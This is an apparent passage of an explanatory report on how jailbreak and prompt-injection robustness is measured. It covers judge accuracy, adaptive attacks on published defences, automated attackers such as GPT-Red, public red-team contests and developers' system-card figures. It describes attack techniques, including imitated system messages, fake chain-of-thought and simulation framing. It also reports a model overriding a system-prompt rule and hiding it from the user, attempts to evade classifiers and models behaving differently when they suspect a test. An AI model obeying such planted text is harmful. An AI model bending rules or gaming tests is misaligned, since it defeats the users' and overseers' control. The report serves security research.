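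When a test repeats each request many times, it matters less if the judge misses some successful attacks, provided it misses them at random. A judge with a recall of 30% would miss most successes in a single-attempt test. But if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the same judge would have a 78% chance of catching at least one success over 100 attempts. Repetition doesn't help if the judge never recognises harm in the style the model produces.

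*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the best evidence on false positives. The researchers ran five attack methods, including Best-of-N, on four open models, and people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The labellers judged only 1,437 of these, about 22%, to be harmful (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues had checked flagged responses by hand, so these results do not directly undermine their figures.

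The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the labelled responses, and on average they were only slightly more accurate than chance. The HarmBench classifier's lowest accuracy was 45%, for one combination of model and method, although Biroli had judged 79% of the responses it flagged as successes in his data to be harmful. The selection was unusually hard to judge because StrongREJECT had already flagged every response in it, and the many obvious refusals were missing. The result therefore does not show that the judges' accuracy is near chance on all responses.

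Angell and colleagues used the same StrongREJECT judge with a similar threshold. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of the requests to a perfectly safe model would count as broken after 10,000 samples each. Only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo counted as broken, so the judge's error rate on Olmo's responses must have been lower. But the error rate may differ between models, so the 74.0% for Llama could be too high.

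Judges can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reports that a dedicated classifier had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%, where precision is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions of 81% to 94% but recalls of only 6% to 65%. When each response counts separately,

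measured rate = true rate · recall / precision

If the true attack success rate is 40%, the classifier would give 47%. A chat model with 90% precision would give 29% if its recall were 65%, and under 3% if its recall were 6%. Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend correcting the attack success rate for precision. This correction removes false positives but does not restore the successes the judge missed, so a tester also has to divide by recall.

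Low recall also weakens a clean result. If the judge recognises only a share t of real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests becomes 3/(t · n). With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3% for a perfect judge, 0.46% for one with 65% recall, and 5% for one with 6% recall.

### What a robustness figure must state

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that testers need to define in advance. The definition has to cover what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker may have, what conditions the attacker works under, and how individual results combine into one figure. The researchers compare careless use of such rates to judging a new treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

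A usable report on the mail assistant might read: "We drew 300 scenarios at random from a published set. Attackers who knew the defence and could see the assistant's replies had up to 10 attempts at each. A program that checked outgoing mail found a leaked file in 2 scenarios, or 0.7%, with a 95% upper limit of 2.1%."

The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps requests in a fictional story with one that keeps rewriting them. In the original test, the rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they limited both attacks to five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the fictional story had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. A curve showing success rates at several attempt limits is more informative than a single figure. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend sending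 the unmodified requests the same number of times, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of asking again.

The description of the judge should include its exact criterion and version, and its precision and recall on a hand-labelled sample of the test's own responses. The sample must include responses the judge did not flag, or it can't reveal successful attacks that the judge missed. Even the program that checks the mail assistant's outgoing messages needs such a sample, because it may miss a paraphrase of the file's contents.

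A reader also needs to know how the testers chose the scenarios and whether the developer had trained the model on any of them. The interval should be based on the 300 scenarios, not the 3,000 possible attempts. It covers only random sampling error, not errors by the judge or differences between the scenarios and real use.

The report must also state what the attackers knew, for example whether they could see refusals, had access to the model's weights or had studied the defence. If they worked from a list of old attacks, the upper limit of 2.1% applies only to attackers who do the same. A larger test would narrow the interval, but it still wouldn't apply to anyone who designs an attack for this particular assistant.

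## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, years before it came up with language models. Developers published many defences that did well against existing adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that the classifier mislabels them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke published defences with attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues, who did the same for language models, count both papers as part of a long pattern in which variants of known, simple attacks defeat defences published at leading conferences.

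Attacks on image classifiers are easy to automate. A short program can calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's error and adjust the picture accordingly, far better than a person can. Text is harder because it consists of separate tokens. One well-known automated attack on language models needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. A serious test of a language-model defence therefore needs human attackers as well as programs.

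The image researchers also found that classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered pictures soon failed against newly altered ones. Training gave meaningful robustness only when a program optimised new attacks against the classifier throughout, and then only against the kinds of attack the program used.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported attacks on 12 published defences. Three defences add protective text to the model's input, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

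The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each proposed an input, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the input. The first adjusted tokens using the model's gradients, as in the attacks on images. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that score well more likely in future. The third was a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a group of over 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes by hand.

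They tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and an attacker plants text in what it reads. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted commands, so it appears below as a model. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack, and the second is that of the search:

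| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting (protective text) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (protective text) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
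| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the benchmark's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The other four defences did no better than MetaSecAlign against the trained attacker. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds protective text, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret.

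The result for GPT-5 Mini without an added defence is the most informative about safety instructions, because only the model's own training protected it. The model resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 75% of them, typically after about 58 queries.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because hundreds of participants count as one attacker, while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

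Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, but only 0.4% succeeded when MELON defended it. Across all models, people still found 69 injections that got past MELON.

### Why each kind of defence failed

Spotlighting marks the trusted part of the input and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are meant for planted text that distracts the model from the user's task. Many successful attacks instead presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task, so reminding the model of the task didn't help. RPO adds protective text optimised against known jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues found that the same types of attack worked with or without these defences.

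The training defences had a similar weakness, because the models had learned to resist attack examples that developers generated in advance. The new attacks mostly imitated system messages, which outrank documents and emails. The model has only learned this ranking, so it can give a good imitation some of the authority of a real system message.

Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published the design of the fourth, Model Armor. The successful injections often looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notes. Some filters already blocked too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, perhaps partly because it interfered with so much legitimate work.

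MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the same tool call occurs in both runs, MELON attributes it to planted text. The check fails if the planted text triggers the call only in the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search came across such texts without a description of MELON's design, and its attacks succeeded 76% of the time. With the description, the success rate rose to 95%.

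Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The trained attacker found text that passed this check but still redefined the main task. Cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that an attacker knows a system's design, and a defence that depends on hiding its design doesn't meet that standard.

### Choosing inputs and repeating attempts

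The fixed attack measures the success rate of inputs that someone chose before seeing the defence. The search looks for the input most likely to succeed in each scenario and gets up to 800 attempts instead of one, so the gap between the two rates combines the effects of choice and repetition. Repetition can succeed even if the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. If every attempt on GPT-5 Mini had a 0.17% chance of success, 800 attempts would break 75% of the scenarios, and a single attempt on each of the 80 scenarios would produce no successes 87% of the time. Repetition without adaptation could therefore produce both rates in the table. However, at a constant 0.17%, the median successful search would take about 270 queries, and Nasr and colleagues measured a median of 58. Adaptation could explain the faster successes, but some scenarios may also have been much easier than others.

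A direct comparison between attackers who adapt and those who don't has to give both the same number of queries. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, did this at OpenAI with a language model as the attacker. In one condition it made independent attempts, and in the other it saw how the target had responded and revised its attack. Revising succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. A forecast based on independent attempts will therefore tend to underestimate an attacker who adapts.

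### Limits of the experiment, and later tests

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. In their view, a defence does not provide real security if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it. A firm may still benefit from a defence that makes attacks too expensive for most people. But the median successful attack in their search took only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. The search did have access to the filters' confidence scores, which outside attackers may lack.

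The researchers mostly tested one defence at a time and used different benchmarks for different defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They also conclude that protective text makes a model no more robust than it is without a defence. The GPT-5 Mini result doesn't fit this conclusion, because Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Spotlighting may have helped a model that was already fairly robust, or the search may have performed unusually badly, since its results varied a lot between runs.

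None of the 12 defences was an enforced limit. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because planted text could not change the plan and so the attack would be bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They also say such designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing software that checks an agent's actions. The test uses attackers who know the software's rules, and the paper describes the outcome of a strong test as unknown.

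Other tests found similar gaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published injection defences earlier in 2025, with success rates above 50% against each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best against static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. That is lower than in the 2025 tests, but the models and attacks were different.

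*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all the secrets in their prompts within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defence that held was a check on the model's responses in ordinary application code, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

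### Training against an automated attacker

If models fail because their training attacks are out of date, a developer can put an attacker into the training process, as the image researchers did. The aim is to choose the model's parameters θ so as to minimise

average over scenarios q of [ max over attacks a in A of p_θ(q, a) ]

where p_θ(q, a) is the chance that attack a succeeds in scenario q, and A is the set of attacks that the automated attacker can find. Ordinary training on a fixed collection replaces the maximum with an average over that collection.

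GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and uses only internally. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. In each round, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and one place to write, such as an email or a web page. It tries drafts on a defending model, sees the results, and submits a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task, which discourages it from refusing everything. Training then updates both models, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as the defender improves.

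GPT-Red also works outside its training environment. OpenAI recreated a public injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict the finding that people beat automated search, because OpenAI compared average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken once any participant succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

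OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The clearest improvement was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. According to the announcement, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's resistance figures imply rates of 94.8% and 4.1%. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

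OpenAI ran these tests itself, and some are much harder to pass than others. GPT-5.6 resisted all the recorded human attacks from the competition, but this was a static test because people had written those attacks against earlier models. In a better test, GPT-Red had live access to GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, and under 4% of its attempts succeeded on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the figure at about 3.8% for the stronger injections and points out that a sizeable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success in every scenario, 20 attempts per scenario would break 54% of the scenarios, or fewer if the chance varied between scenarios with the same average.

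### Attacks the trainer did not find

Training against GPT-Red protects a model against attacks in A and those similar enough for the training to generalise to them. To test how far it generalises, Wallace and colleagues kept some data out of GPT-5.6's training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all data on agentic coding. Resistance rose above 50% on these held-out tests and reached 89% on the best of them. The model had not seen these attacks, so the results show generalisation, and labelling errors may have led the tests to understate it. Even at 89% resistance, 11% of attacks succeed, which is over 200 times the model's failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of attack.

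GPT-5.6's training also seems to have been less interactive than the formula suggests. According to the announcement, OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6. This produced a far larger and more varied set of training attacks than earlier defences had, but GPT-Red does not keep adapting to the model that OpenAI releases. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes a separate automated search that used over 700,000 GPU hours. The report presents the model's safeguards as a series of barriers, in case an attacker gets past one.

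Training a model against a more successful attacker does not always make it more robust. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers on Qwen3-4B. One succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and the other in 33%. After training against the first, the model failed 47.5% of the time under the strongest of three new attacks, compared with 27.5% after training against the second. The researchers attribute this partly to both attackers settling on a few strategies and rewording them. OpenAI saw the same repetition when it trained an attacker against a single defender, and dealt with it by using many defenders with different weaknesses.

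PIPETTE instead rewards the attacker for strategies it has not used before. On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded against the resulting models 0% to 10% of the time, and the models stayed about as useful as before. This is among the best results for a defence that relies on training alone. However, He and colleagues tested their own defence, and they used two existing search methods. One was the search used by Nasr and colleagues, who had warned developers against treating such attacks as a target.

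A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026) presents another training defence and describes an attempt to test it with PISmith, a published automated attacker. PISmith failed every time against most of the defended models, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers declined to count this as evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows why such caution is justified. PISmith also scored 0% against two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. But when the same attacker, a model with only 4 billion parameters, first practised on less robust models, it succeeded in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra, with 10 attempts per case. The choice of practice models mattered greatly, as leaving out one stage reduced the result for Terra to 1.6%. Without further training, the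 attacker that had practised on Terra also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna. These figures don't directly measure how well training with GPT-Red withstands attack, because OpenAI's announcement gives its results for Sol, and it is unclear whether Luna and Terra had the same training.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind varied the attacker's strength while keeping everything else the same. They built 100 scenarios in which planted text is meant to make an agent call an unrelated tool. In each attack, 16 copies of an attacking model worked together and shared notes. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and Gemini 4 Argon as the target, no attack succeeded within 150 queries. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 scenarios give a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the success rate.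 When Argon was also the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 of the same scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320.

These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The planted goals were harmless, which gave the target no reason to refuse the action itself, and the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the attack broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in 25 queries against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. The effect of a stronger attacker is still clear, because the target and the scenarios stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the attacks from another copy of itself, but only 34% of those from Argon. A firm that keeps using an older model therefore faces a rising risk, since attackers can switch to a stronger model as soon as one comes out.

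## Public competitions and developers' own test results

Public competitions bring more attackers to a model than most research teams can recruit. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a website where anyone can attack anonymised models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes one of these contests. The organisers set up 44 simulated deployments and gave each agent rules, such as not showing one patient's records to another. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. They got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every forbidden behaviour.

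Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%, and these are the actions the firm with the mail assistant has to worry about. These are success rates per user session, and a session could include several attempts. Across all attempts, about 3.4% succeeded. Participants also chose which scenarios to work on, so the difference may not be entirely due to whether the attack was indirect or direct.

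The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models, including some that had not been in the contest, failed on nearly all the behaviours.

### Attacks that hide themselves

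Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a second contest with a harder task, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored the reply. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. This is close to the 3.4% from the first contest, but the models and success criteria differed, so the similarity doesn't mean much.

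Attack success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5's rate implies about 60 successes in roughly 12,000 attempts, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If every scenario had been equally easy and had received the same number of attempts, about 30 would have had at least one success. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but it is large enough to suggest that the model was much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

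For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of working attacks during the contest, even against the most robust models.

Dziemian and colleagues also retested 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a substitute model, but the substitute must be robust.

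One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once someone has found such a template, other attackers need only change a few words to reuse it.

The participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that outsiders usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the measured success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. The rates are not a true upper bound, because they average over skilled and unskilled participants. A few people contributed a large share of the successes, and an attacker as skilled as they were would succeed more often than the average.

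### Repeated attempts in system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. Some cards are much more detailed than others. Anthropic breaks down prompt injection results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered injection in one section, which dealt with known attacks against connectors.

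The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The benchmark was probably ART, which Anthropic lists as its Gray Swan test in the model's system card. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The lower measured rate at 100 attempts means that successful attacks cluster in some scenarios.

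These figures fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The model gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. But three data points are too few to establish that the remaining 37% of scenarios are unbreakable. If the unbroken share fell by the same proportion from 100 to 1,000 attempts as it did from 10 to 100, the success rate would reach about 79%.

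Anthropic also reported a rate of only 1% for Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. This is lower than the 63% partly because it is the share of individual attacks that worked, while the 63% is the share of environments that eventually broke. The extension also had its own safeguards. In the second Gray Swan contest, participants succeeded on 0.5% of their attempts against the same model, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks, 2.5% worked. The success rates for single attacks in the four tests were 0.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 4.7%, and the tests differed mainly in their attacks and safeguards.

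By mid-2026 Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on ART for several releases, so Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan, government institutes and several developers built it from another contest, and chose attacks that worked on many models. The last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if every attempt had the same independent chance of success:

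| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The fall from 5.5% to Opus 5's 2.0% measures progress, because both models faced the same attacks. Among models from other developers, the best result was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. Opus 4.5's 63% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the benchmarks and the numbers of attempts differ.

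Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. If this difference affected the comparison, it probably made the other models look better. Selection could make them look worse. After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan gave each developer the data on attacks against its own models to help with robustness research. A developer that trains on such data may do better against similar attacks than against new ones. The IPI attacks are also a static test set that people wrote against earlier models.

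The results for OpenAI's models show how much a claim of progress can depend on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). On the IPI benchmark, the rates after 15 attempts were almost the same, at 20.0% for Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Both results can be correct, because the first benchmark contains direct attacks and the second indirect ones. But each company chose which test to publish, and Anthropic's card reports on a competitor.

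### Coding, computer use and browsing

A model's robustness also depends on its task. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If this test did too, the safeguards' apparent benefit comes from a difference of three scenarios.

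The Opus 5 card makes it possible to compare two models on the same tests. In the table, both models use extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios that broke at least once:

| Environment | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
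| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, 10 attempts | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Anthropic released these two models two months apart, and the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of 8 to 13 in every environment. The first two result columns exclude added safeguards, so this improvement is in the models themselves. The number of broken scenarios fell less in coding, from 23 to 13, and an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in a third of the scenarios.

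Opus 5's failures also cluster in a few scenarios. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, or about 48 times. All of these successes came from 11 scenarios with 10 attempts each, where attacks worked more than 40% of the time. Attacks always failed in the other scenarios, so the 3.70% average describes hardly any individual scenario. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. Because that test had only 14 scenarios, the result is compatible with the true share of vulnerable scenarios being as high as about 30%.

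Newer models are not always more robust. With thinking on, the attack success rate in browsing was 5.9% for Mythos Preview, 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Thinking lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 in coding (17.44% without it) but seems to have raised it in browsing (17.8% without it). A firm can't assume that a result will still hold when it changes the model, the task or the settings.

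Anthropic calls these evaluations adaptive, and says that its attackers have more opportunity than real ones, who risk detection with every attempt and don't know the target. But in the coding test, the automated attacker was trained on earlier models and then used against the new ones. This is less demanding than the tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which the attackers revised their inputs against the system under attack. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack earlier models live, but this programme was not ready when it published the Opus 5 card.

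### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

In the browser test, attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 when Anthropic's strongest safeguards, known as auto mode, were on. Without those safeguards, they broke 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used thinking and 15 when it did not. One part of auto mode inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both parts independently.

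Mythos 5 also had no failures with auto mode on, although almost a third of the attacks worked without it. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 81 to one. Opus 5's zero failures are therefore mostly evidence about auto mode, since Mythos 5, a much less robust model, got the same result. The 3.70% figure is a better measure of how well Opus 5 itself ignores planted commands in a browser.

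For the whole system, the rule of three means that up to about 2.3% of scenarios could still break under the same attacks. That limit assumes the scenarios were drawn independently from those users will meet, but Anthropic selected them by hand.

A similar result of zero successful attacks failed to predict what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked about 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small, and results from one attack do not establish a general failure rate. Rehberger's attack did not tell the model to do anything harmful, so a test built around planted commands might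 not include it.

### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Most of these results concern rules that developers train into a model, but the Opus 5 card also has evidence on rules that they write into the system prompt. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the system prompt contains safety instructions. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better there than through its programming interface without a system prompt, both in single requests and in longer conversations. The company attributes the difference to the instructions, so written rules do seem to add to the effect of training.

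The system prompt did not improve results in every test. In a new test of longer conversations about elections, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time with or without the prompt. Sonnet 5 did so 91% of the time without it and 87% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The simulated users in this test gradually escalated their requests, but they were not searching for a way around a particular system prompt.

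Models have also improved more at resisting injection than at refusing malicious users. As a coding agent, Opus 5 refused 89.0% of plainly malicious requests, such as requests to create malware, compared with 89.4% for Opus 4.8. About one request in nine therefore succeeded without a jailbreak, although Anthropic ran this test without safeguards that its products may have. When the agents operated a computer, however, the refusal rate rose from 81.7% for Opus 4.8 to 93.75% for Opus 5.

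While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had broken a rule without an attacker involved. The system prompt told the model not to use certain commands to fetch web pages. The model noted the rule in its reasoning, argued that it could not have been meant to cover the case, and used one of the commands without telling the user. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but an attacker who can influence how the model interprets its task could try to make them more common.

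### Results since Opus 5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes the new model as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but was more likely than previous models, in at least some situations, to follow malicious instructions. When Anthropic tested its models as agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with legitimate security work, so a developer who reduces unnecessary refusals may also lose some necessary ones.

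The smaller Haiku 5.5 followed in October. It largely matched Anthropic's leading models in resisting adaptive attackers during coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On a Gray Swan benchmark, however, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly when it operated a computer through the screen. The two results support different conclusions about whether a firm could save money by replacing a larger model with Haiku 5.5.

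Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones. The failure rate is therefore 0.01% for direct injections and 2.87% for indirect ones, nearly 300 times as high. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails. It can't be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% on the IPI benchmark because the attacks differ.

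Developers' tests may also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate would be lower than its rate in real use. Opus 5 expressed such suspicions less often than its predecessors, so this concern applies less to its results.

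### Tests by outside companies

Outside tests keep developers from grading their own work, but the testers have interests too. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attackers reworded requests after a refusal, adopted roles and escalated gradually. Most of these attacks are jailbreaks.

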